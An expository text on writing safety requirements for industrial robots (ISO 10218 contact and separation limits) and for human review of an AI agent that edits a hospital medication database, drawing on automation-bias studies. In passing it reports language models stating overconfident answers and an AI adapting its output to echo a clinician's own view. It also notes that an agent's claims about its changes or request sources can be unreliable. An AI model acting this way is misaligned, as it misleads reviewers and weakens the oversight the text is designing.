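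To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body region as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing the spring until the force reaches the limit F stores the energy F²/2k. The energy available in a collision is ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and μ combines the effective masses of the robot (mᵣ) and the body region (mₕ) as mᵣmₕ/(mᵣ + mₕ). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

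v = F / √(kμ)

With invented values of 100 newtons for the force limit, 50 newtons per millimetre for the stiffness, 1 kilogram for the person's hand and 10 kilograms for the robot arm, the speed limit is 0.47 m/s. Doubling the permitted force doubles the speed limit, but doubling the arm's mass barely changes it because the hand is so much lighter. For a light body part, the speed limit therefore depends much more on the force limit than on the robot's mass.

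ISO/TS 15066 bases its limits on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each place began to hurt. The pressure limits are the 75th percentile of these values. Limits for a brief impact are generally twice those for clamping.

People disagree about whether these limits are too high or too low. At the 75th percentile, about three quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain, so contact at that level would probably hurt most workers. But pain usually starts well before injury, so a requirement meant only to prevent injury could perhaps set higher limits. The right limit depends on which adverse consequence the writer has listed. The data are also limited because the volunteers were healthy, and a worker with a bruised or arthritic hand may feel pain much earlier.

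Integrators measure a robot's impact by letting it hit a device whose spring and padding imitate the body. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that recent biomechanical studies have examined this approach critically. Integrators also have to rely on experience to choose which points to measure, and could miss the worst one.

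Bricher and Müller measured contact forces and pressures for a robot that tightens screws on an engine block. The maximum speeds they derived from the clamping limits were 50 mm/s near the skull or lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands, chest or upper arms, and 200 mm/s near the thighs. These speeds apply only to that task, since a different tool or arm position would change the forces. Even the highest is an eighth of the robot's full speed of 1.6 m/s, which is why factories prefer to keep people at a distance when they can.

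### What the 2025 edition changed

ISO 10218 has two parts, Part 1 for robot manufacturers and Part 2 for integrators. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and absorbed separate guidance on grippers and on stations where people load parts by hand.

The separation formula is now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to use it. The contact limits are in an informative annex, which is guidance. Hartmann and colleagues still consider them an essential reference, because the main text points to them and requires integrators to measure forces and pressures. They also write that the new edition has fully absorbed ISO/TS 15066, but ISO's introduction refers only to "most of the requirements". Anyone who has copied a clause from the specification should therefore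 check whether it is in the new edition. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, expects the specification to return as a standard of its own. She led the working group behind the revision and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots.

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, and its safety functions must be more reliable. A Class I robot can still injure someone, because 50 newtons behind a sharp edge can cut. For the same reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, which includes the tool, the workpiece and the program, can be collaborative. In ISO's example, handling a hot metal bolt carries a different risk from handling a large box of paper tissues.

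Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few, according to Nelson Shea, who writes that every manufacturer has gaps to close. She expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027. Some of the new functions limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, which gives integrators dependable values for the separation formula. If a robot lacks these limits, its manufacturer must supply stopping data measured at 33%, 66% and 100% of the robot's speed, load and reach. Checksums protect the software settings for safety functions, and both parts now require an assessment of cyber threats.

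Part 2 does not cover medical uses, the movement of mobile platforms or places open to the public, among other exclusions (ISO, 2025). A robot that carries medicines through a hospital corridor would need other rules, even if its arm had previously been used in a car factory.

### Why a learned detector is hard to certify

A functional safety level sets how reliably a safety function must work. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, while IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SIL). According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class II robot must reach PL d and SIL 2, while a Class I robot needs only PL b or SIL 1. At PL d, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, compared with once in 100,000 hours at PL b.

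For a relay or a laser scanner, engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of the parts, the faults the device detects in itself and any duplicate channels. They control design errors through reviews and a documented development process. Both methods work poorly for a neural network, which can miss a crouching worker even when no part has failed, and has no line of code a reviewer could identify as the mistake.

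Testing alone cannot show that a detector is reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a tester would need about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous failure. A single robot would take over 340 years. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but retraining the network would create a new detector, and the tester would have to justify counting hours from the old one.

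Bricher and Müller tested four learned detectors with a depth camera. The delay in the table is the time from when the camera could first see the person to when the robot had slowed down. The last column shows the time the robot took to complete its screwing task.

| What the detector finds | Longest delay | Person's travel in that time | Error in depth | Task time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
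| A box around the body | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| The outline of the body | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| The joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| The outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner, for comparison | | | | 27.0 s |

The most accurate detector was also the slowest, so an integrator who chooses it can be more certain of the person's position but has to allow for the person walking farther before the robot responds. All four detectors made the robot faster than the laser scanner did, by about 15% in the best case. Bricher and Müller acknowledge that none of them is ready to protect people. They tested one person on one task, and the body-recognition detector missed the person in some poses. They also took the longest delay from 300 seconds of measurement, but a safety case needs the worst delay that can occur, including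 delays caused by hardware faults and slow communication between computers.

A timer can detect a late result, but when a detector wrongly reports an empty workspace, the controller receives no indication of the error. The separation formula does not catch it either, because the controller calculates distances only to people who have been detected.

In 2021, Adigun and colleagues found that the robot standards had no specific guidance on machine learning, and that nobody had settled what counts as acceptable behaviour from a learned component. They also cite research in which testing a network on stored data revealed fewer safety violations than testing it in a running system. ISO's list of the main changes in the 2025 edition of Part 2 includes collaborative applications, functional safety and cybersecurity, but not learned components.

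Joint committees of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are working on the functional safety of AI in general. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing functional safety standards, can assess it with additional methods, or have no adequate method yet. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that operates near one, and describes how a conventional safety function can guard AI-controlled equipment. The follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

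For the car door, a conventional guard could lead to requirements like these:

> When the safety-rated scanner detects a person within the protective separation distance, the controller shall slow the arm to the contact speed or stop it. The vision component may reduce the arm's speed but shall never raise it above what the scanner permits. If the vision component delivers no result for 0.2 seconds, the controller shall slow the arm to the contact speed.

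The contact speed is the lowest of the limits for the body parts the arm could hit, and the 0.2 seconds is an invented figure. A tester can feed the vision component pictures of an empty workspace while a test dummy approaches, and check that the arm still slows down in time. The integrator then has to show the required safety level only for the scanner, the controller and the arm. The drawback is losing the 15% gain, which came from letting the robot move fast in situations where a scanner would have slowed it. Until someone can certify a learned detector, a factory can use one to add safety restrictions but has no sound basis for using it to relax them.

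### What the limits leave out

The formula assumes that the person is walking. Someone running at 3 m/s towards the arm in the worked example would need 1.65 metres of separation. With the 1.09 metres calculated for walking, they would reach the arm before it stopped. A factory can reduce this risk by keeping the robot away from routes where people may run, such as the way to an emergency exit.

A robot's unexpected movements can also hurt someone without breaking a limit. The sorting arm that Adigun and colleagues studied may move unexpectedly when it misclassifies an object. If such an arm suddenly reverses at a permitted speed and distance, a startled worker may step back into a passing forklift. A writer could require the arm to signal every change of direction beforehand, and a tester could check that it does, but not whether the signal keeps workers from being startled.

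The formulas do not account for fatigue. They give the same distance for the first and last hours of a shift, although a tired worker may leave a hand on the edge of the door for longer. The contact limits apply to each contact separately, so a robot arm that bumps the same forearm 200 times a day could stay within the limits every time. The factory could cap the number of contacts per shift and have the controller count them, but the Mainz tests offer no basis for choosing the cap.

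Stress is harder still to express as a limit. A worker may dread a robot arm even if it always stops in time, or hurry because it sets the pace. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider this stress but sets no threshold for it. Requirements can at least include a control that lets the worker slow the arm without giving a reason, and a log of how often people use it. A rise in use after a software update would be a reason for the factory to ask its workers what had changed.

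## Specifying what the person must know and when to rely on the AI

The separation distance protects a worker who knows nothing about the robot's controller, but the hospital's approval gate works only if the engineer can tell a good draft from a bad one. That requires information about both the agent and the medicine. A writer can specify what the system displays, and a tester can check it. This check doesn't show whether the display leads people to rely on the AI appropriately, and experiments with doctors give reason to doubt that it does.

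### Five things to display

According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American report with a military focus, designers need to make an AI's limits clear to its users, but much of the research on explaining AI has served developers instead. The table lists requirements for the medication database that cover these limits and four other kinds of information. Its figures are invented.

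| Information | Requirement | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System status | The approval tool shall show whether the agent is running, stopped or unreachable, and when it last read each value on display. | Cut the connection and check that the status changes within five seconds. |
| Mode change | Before the agent starts merging duplicates without approval, the tool shall display the new mode until the engineer acknowledges it. | Switch the mode while the engineer has another draft open. |
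| Uncertainty | Each draft shall carry a probability that it is correct. Of the drafts marked 90%, between 85% and 95% shall be correct. | Compare 1,000 drafts marked 90% with pharmacists' verdicts. |
| Reasons | For each changed value, the tool shall display the passage of the fault report and the reference entry that the change relies on. | Supply an entry that contradicts the draft and check that the engineer sees the entry itself. |
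| Limits | For a dosage form outside the tested set, the agent shall draft nothing and shall give the reason. | If the tested set holds only tablets and liquids, report a fault in a skin patch. |

The row on mode changes is meant to prevent cases where an engineer thinks the agent still waits for approval and so does not watch the merges it makes alone.

An agent could meet the requirement in the row on uncertainty without helping the engineer decide which drafts to check. If it is right 98% of the time, it could mark every draft as 98% likely to be right, and its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. The writer therefore needs a second requirement, for example that at least 80% of the wrong drafts shall be among the 10% of drafts with the lowest probabilities.

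Language models do not supply such probabilities reliably. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, reports that deployed models rarely express doubt unless prompted, and are strongly overconfident when they do. In experiments, people relied too much on these confident statements and made more errors.

Conformal prediction uses a model's results on past cases, rather than its self-reported confidence, to decide when an agent should ask for help. Suppose pharmacists have determined the correct unit for 499 past faults. For each fault, a developer computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct unit. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 475th as a cut-off, because 475 is 95% of 500. For a new fault, the agent lists every unit whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If new faults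 resemble the old ones, the list will contain the correct unit at least 95% of the time on average. When the list contains more than one unit, the agent asks for help.

The guarantee does not hold for unfamiliar kinds of fault, where a warning would help most. The row on limits therefore uses a fixed rule about dosage forms instead of relying on the model to detect cases beyond its limits. How to state an acceptable level of uncertainty in a requirement is also an open research question, according to the National Academies.

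### How many errors remain after review

Better information should help the person find errors, but a reviewer can also reject output that was right. Suppose an AI handles N cases and errs in a share e of them. The person misses a share m of these errors and wrongly overrides a share w of the correct outputs. The number of errors left is then:

N × [e × m + (1 − e) × w]

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, 20 of which the AI gets wrong. It assumes that the person corrects every error they notice and that every wrong override replaces a correct output with an incorrect one.

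| Reviewer | AI errors missed | Errors added by overrides | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Misses 10%, overrides 1% | 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Misses 60%, overrides 1% | 12 | 9.8 | 21.8 |
| Misses 60%, overrides 0.5% | 12 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| Misses 10%, overrides 2% | 2 | 19.6 | 21.6 |

The last reviewer catches nine in ten of the AI's errors but still leaves more errors than the AI alone. The AI produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so overriding even a small share of the correct ones can add more errors than the reviewer removes. If the person overrides 1% of correct outputs, the review reduces total errors only if they miss fewer than about 51% of the AI's errors.

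A more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If a new model errs in only 5 of the 1,000 cases, the careful reviewer from the second row misses 0.5 of those errors on average and adds almost 10 new ones. Review then roughly doubles the number of errors, even though the reviewer works exactly as before. A hospital that upgrades its model therefore has to recalculate whether review still helps.

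The total counts all errors equally, which would mislead the hospital. If the engineer rejects a correct draft, the old record stays in place, and a faulty dose limit stays marked "disputed" until a pharmacist looks at it. If the engineer approves a wrong draft, a wrong dose limit may go into use. Even the reviewer who misses 60% of wrong drafts cuts wrong approvals from 20 to 12, so the hospital may want to keep the review and accept the extra delays. A requirement should set separate limits for the two kinds of error.

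The second uncertainty requirement could help too. Suppose the agent flags its 100 least certain drafts, which include 16 of the 20 errors, and the engineer reviews only those. A careful engineer misses 1.6 of the 16 errors, adds 0.8 by overriding correct drafts, and never sees the other 4. That leaves 6.4 errors instead of 11.8, because the engineer can't wrongly override any of the 900 mostly correct drafts left unreviewed. For dose limits, however, the 4 unseen errors may justify reviewing every draft.

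### Experiments with wrong advice

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments on automation bias, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Even the very experienced readers failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, which is above the break-even point in the example.

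Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

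If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The physicians were also free to ignore the AI, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none.

The effects of AI advice vary widely across tasks. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was not. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same article contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

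*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much more encouraging results from a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), close to the rate in the worked example. Only 12 observations, a tenth of the AI's errors, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The full miss rate may be higher, since a pathologist could also have been wrong without the AI.

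One difference is how often the AI was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues used wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and the trial in Pakistan used them in half. People who see that many errors have more chances to become suspicious, so a high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate automation bias. But errors that researchers write to be convincing may be harder to spot than an AI's own.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the notes of specialists who received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the specialists were not copying the chatbot, but this does not show how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

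People also reject correct advice far more often than the 1% in the worked example. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, found that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases. At that rate, a reviewer in the example would add more than 150 errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected 104 AI recommendations that differed from their first diagnosis, and only 33 of their final diagnoses in those cases were correct. The AI was still useful overall, because clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed only 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones.

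### Is the pair better than its stronger half?

Results from single tasks do not show how people and AI perform together in general. The usual baseline is the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It found that combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

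*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives figures from the same meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64). When the person was the stronger partner, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). The worked example shows one way this can happen. As the AI becomes more accurate, a larger share of the outputs a reviewer overrides are correct.

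The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older, non-generative AI. A successor by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), published in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap, so it may not have grown, though more capable models have evidently not removed it.

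Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each step. The averages are a reason to measure all three conditions (the person alone, the AI alone and both together), but they don't predict the results at any one hospital.

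Average performance is not enough to decide whether a person should be involved. A hospital may need a pharmacist's approval for legal reasons or because the pharmacist can stop a rare fatal error. The hospital then has to specify the review so that it does less harm in other cases.

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The studies typically had one session and no practice trials, with a median of 30 tasks. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, which tells participants which answers were right. Results were better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without (g = −0.17), but the interval for the difference just includes zero. No study deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that gave it may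 have differed in other ways.

### When reasons make people accept errors

An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used CORA, a language model that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports.

Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

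| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were more likely to accept an answer when its citation seemed to support it, whether or not the answer was correct. The groups in the lower row are small, and the confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers did not assign citations at random, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, so the citation may not have caused the change of mind. An attacker who can plant a plausible source could still exploit this weakness.

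Other studies generally agree, though not unanimously. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the loss. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often increased trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians accept more incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also found over-reliance where explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

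Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. In Berger and colleagues' analysis of studies with explanations, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone if participants got no feedback (g = −0.31). With feedback the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it is based on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues associate explanations with larger gains over people working alone. The two findings are compatible, because people can do better with the AI than they would alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

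Moghaddam and Alipour offer a more practical criterion: explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make the AI's output easy to check. To meet this criterion, the first table requires the reference entry itself to be displayed. An engineer can compare "maximum 50 micrograms" with "maximum 50 milligrams" in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the agent chose milligrams takes longer to read and gives the engineer nothing to compare. The writer could also forbid the agent to add any explanation that does not quote a record or the report.

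### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have the person form a judgement before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order against the reverse with 70 American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, gave its answers to the AI, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements.

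Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI scored 75%, which was also the trial's baseline for clinicians without AI, and 82% after revising. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect differences of about 10 points. The AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than the other group.

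These results do not support deciding first as a way to raise average scores. They are also weak evidence on whether it protects against bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors. CORA's physicians recorded their own answers first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct ones when CORA was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points (9.6 for students). That drop is far smaller than the one among Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the AI's suggestion as they rated, but the tasks differ too much to credit the order alone.

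Everett and colleagues also found that the AI adapted to the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. An AI that repeats the person's view is no longer a second opinion, and telling the model to disregard the clinician's input did not always work. If the hospital wants its reviewers to decide first, it could therefore require:

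> For a change to a dose limit, the approval tool shall prompt the reviewer for the correct value before it displays the agent's draft. The agent shall complete the draft before it receives the reviewer's value. If the reviewer's value differs from the value in the draft, the tool shall display both beside the reference entry.

A tester can check the order in the log. The rule makes sense only if the reviewer is a pharmacist, not the on-call engineer.

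An independent warning has better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians and six cases, in which three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

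The rating was an average from three language models of different families. The trial therefore tested a separate check of the answer and its display together, so it cannot show which one helped. For the hospital, the traffic light should come from something other than the agent, such as the pharmacists' reference list or a second model. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, a green light will make those mistakes more persuasive.

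A simple warning that the AI can be wrong may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in an experiment where 175 students classified invented tissue samples, a warning made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The finding comes from students and an imaginary disease. Outcome feedback costs little more, so the hospital could also require the tool to show each reviewer, within a week, which of their decisions a pharmacist later reversed.

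### Skills that fade

All these remedies assume that the person can still judge the case without help. The best-known evidence that this ability may decline is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI.

The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the skill. But Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, and tired doctors may miss more growths. The patients may also have differed. Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without the AI because they had come to expect its help. In that case, a reminder might work as well as retraining.

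Other evidence is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop forming their own diagnoses, but much of the evidence for this comes from opinion pieces and surveys. Vaccaro and colleagues cautioned in 2026 that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. A typical experiment lasts one session, too short to observe a decline in skill over months.

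A requirement for continued practice can specify how often someone practises or how well they perform. The rule that sends every tenth fault to the engineer is of the first kind. Aviation has similar rules, under which a pilot may normally carry passengers only after three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Such rules are easy to inspect, but an engineer could repair ten missing units a month and still be unable to rebuild a damaged table. The hospital could add a rule of the second kind:

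> Every three months, each on-call engineer shall repair a damaged copy of the database without the agent's help. The engineer shall identify every altered record and restore it within 60 minutes. An engineer who fails shall not be on call alone until they pass a repeat exercise.

The 60 minutes should be based on how long wards can manage without the database. The three-month interval is a guess, because no study has established how quickly this skill fades. If the hospital tests engineers before it introduces the agent and keeps the results, it can shorten the interval when scores fall. Without the earlier test, it would be hard to tell whether the agent caused the drop, a problem that also affects the colonoscopy study.

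### Can a tester check "calibrated trust"?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is. A specification could require calibrated trust, but trust is a state of mind, and asking people about it is a poor test. The nurses in the pilot study reported lower trust in incorrect recommendations, yet accepted half of them. In the autism study, confidence with the AI did not follow its accuracy. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the same weakness. It requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but someone can be aware of the bias and still show it.

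A tester can observe decisions instead. Chanda and colleagues use two measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

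Both measures would be 100% if reliance were perfectly appropriate. CORA's physicians scored 64.3% on the first and 64.6% on the second. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so a requirement has to set a minimum for each. The problem with citations also appeared only when the researchers separated the cases instead of combining them.

The measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at first. In the ear study, 33 of the 46 lost diagnoses were cases where the clinician had been right, the AI had agreed, and the clinician then changed the answer. The measures also leave out cases in which both are wrong, where nobody raises an alarm. They also require the person to answer first without the AI, so they cannot describe a workplace where people see the advice straight away.

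For an approval gate, the miss rate and the override rate from the worked example are easier to measure. The hospital can insert drafts that it knows to be wrong:

> Each quarter, the hospital shall place 29 drafts with a wrong dose limit among the ordinary drafts. The reviewers shall reject all 29 and no more than 1% of the drafts that pharmacists confirm as correct. If the reviewers miss either target, the agent shall not draft dose corrections until they meet both in a new trial. The database shall discard every planted draft, even if a reviewer approves it.

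The test uses 29 wrong drafts because reviewers who miss 10% of wrong drafts would catch 29 in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. If the reviewers catch all 29, the hospital can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below 10%. The test is harsh, because reviewers who miss only 2% would fail it in about 44% of quarters. A larger trial could allow a few misses, but it would take longer and require more of the reviewers' attention. The result also describes the reviewers as a group, so a good result could mask one careless reviewer among several good ones.

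At 20 drafts a night, the planted errors make up about 1.6% of a quarter's drafts. The earlier estimate for dangerous doses that no automatic check stops was one in 1,000, so reviewers would see errors much more often than without the trial. This may make them read more carefully, which would lower the measured miss rate below that of a hospital that plants no errors. Planting errors permanently would help sustain any extra care.

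Choosing which errors to plant is harder. A tenfold dose is easy to write and fairly easy to notice. The correction that gave levothyroxine the wrong unit was among 640 records, most of them right, and nobody on the hospital's staff would have thought of that error beforehand. The trial can only test whether reviewers reject the kinds of error it contains, so every mistake the agent actually makes needs to be added to the list.

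## Specifying who may act, who approves and how control changes hands

The trial with planted errors measures how well reviewers judge the drafts they receive. The hospital still has to decide which drafts need a reviewer. Its specification should assign every action to the agent alone, to the agent after approval, or to a person alone. It also has to cover what happens when someone takes over from the agent or stops it, and when nobody answers.

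### Dividing the actions

The assignment depends on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much time there is. Reversibility needs care, because a rollback comes too late for a patient who has already received the wrong dose. An action should therefore count as reversible only if

time to notice the mistake + time to undo it < time until someone is harmed.

Mistakenly merging two entries as duplicates meets this condition if a nightly comparison finds the error before any ward needs the missing entry, but setting a wrong dose limit does not, because a doctor may prescribe from it within minutes.

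The writer then compares the available time with the time an approval takes, including the wait for someone to see the request. If harm could occur first, an approval gate cannot be relied on to prevent it, so the agent may act alone, but only to protect people and only in a way that someone can reverse, such as marking a dose limit as disputed. A ward that sees the mark knows not to rely on the limit and can call the pharmacy while the correction waits for approval.

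| Action | Worst result of a mistake | Reversible before harm? | Time available | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark a dose limit as disputed | needless calls to the pharmacy | yes | a minute | agent alone |
| Merge duplicates with identical contents | inconvenience | yes | a day | agent alone |
| Correct a dose limit, unit or warning | death | no | hours, once marked | agent, after a pharmacist approves |
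| Delete records permanently | lost data | no | days | engineer alone |
| Edit the pharmacists' reference list | death | no | days | pharmacist alone |

The last two actions are rare and can wait, so a draft from the agent would save little work. Another reason to keep the agent away from the reference list is that the list is the main check on the agent.

Anthropic similarly divides the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, into three tiers, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files inside the project, because version control lets the user review the edits. A second AI model checks everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. The hospital can't copy the middle tier for dose limits, because wards act on a new value immediately.

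Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), they made up 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models. But Claude classified the actions, and it might have counted a changed dose limit as reversible.

The database should use the fields that would change, not the agent's description of the change, to determine which row of the table applies. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) likewise warns that an agent's claim about where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

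### The approval load

Suppose a supplier renames its products, and during the changeover the agent sends 60 requests an hour to one reviewer. Reading a request properly takes 90 seconds, so an hour's requests take 90 minutes to read, and the gate cannot work as written. The reviewer gets through 40 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After half an hour, a new request has ten others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes, at which point the agent has to stop waiting and alert someone else. To keep up, the reviewer would have to read less of each request.

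If the gate covers only the six riskiest requests, reading them takes 9 minutes an hour. The automatic checks on doses, units and the number of records still apply to the other 54.

Time is not the only limit. The hospital has already assumed that a reviewer may approve anything after ten drafts in a shift. At six an hour, a reviewer reaches that point after an hour and 40 minutes. An eight-hour changeover would produce 48 requests and need five reviewers, unless the trial with planted errors shows that reviewers stay careful for longer. The requirement could read:

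> The database shall require a pharmacist's approval for every change to a dose limit, unit or interaction warning, whatever reason the agent gives. No reviewer shall receive more than ten requests in a shift. The agent shall hold any further request, and the prescribing screens shall mark the affected record as disputed until a reviewer is free.

A tester can replay a changeover and check that the eleventh request waits. If disputed marks pile up, the hospital has too few reviewers for the work it has given the agent.

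### What people do with permission prompts

Coding agents provide the best data on how people respond to constant requests for permission, though much of it comes from one vendor. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests from an agent that is right 98% of the time. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

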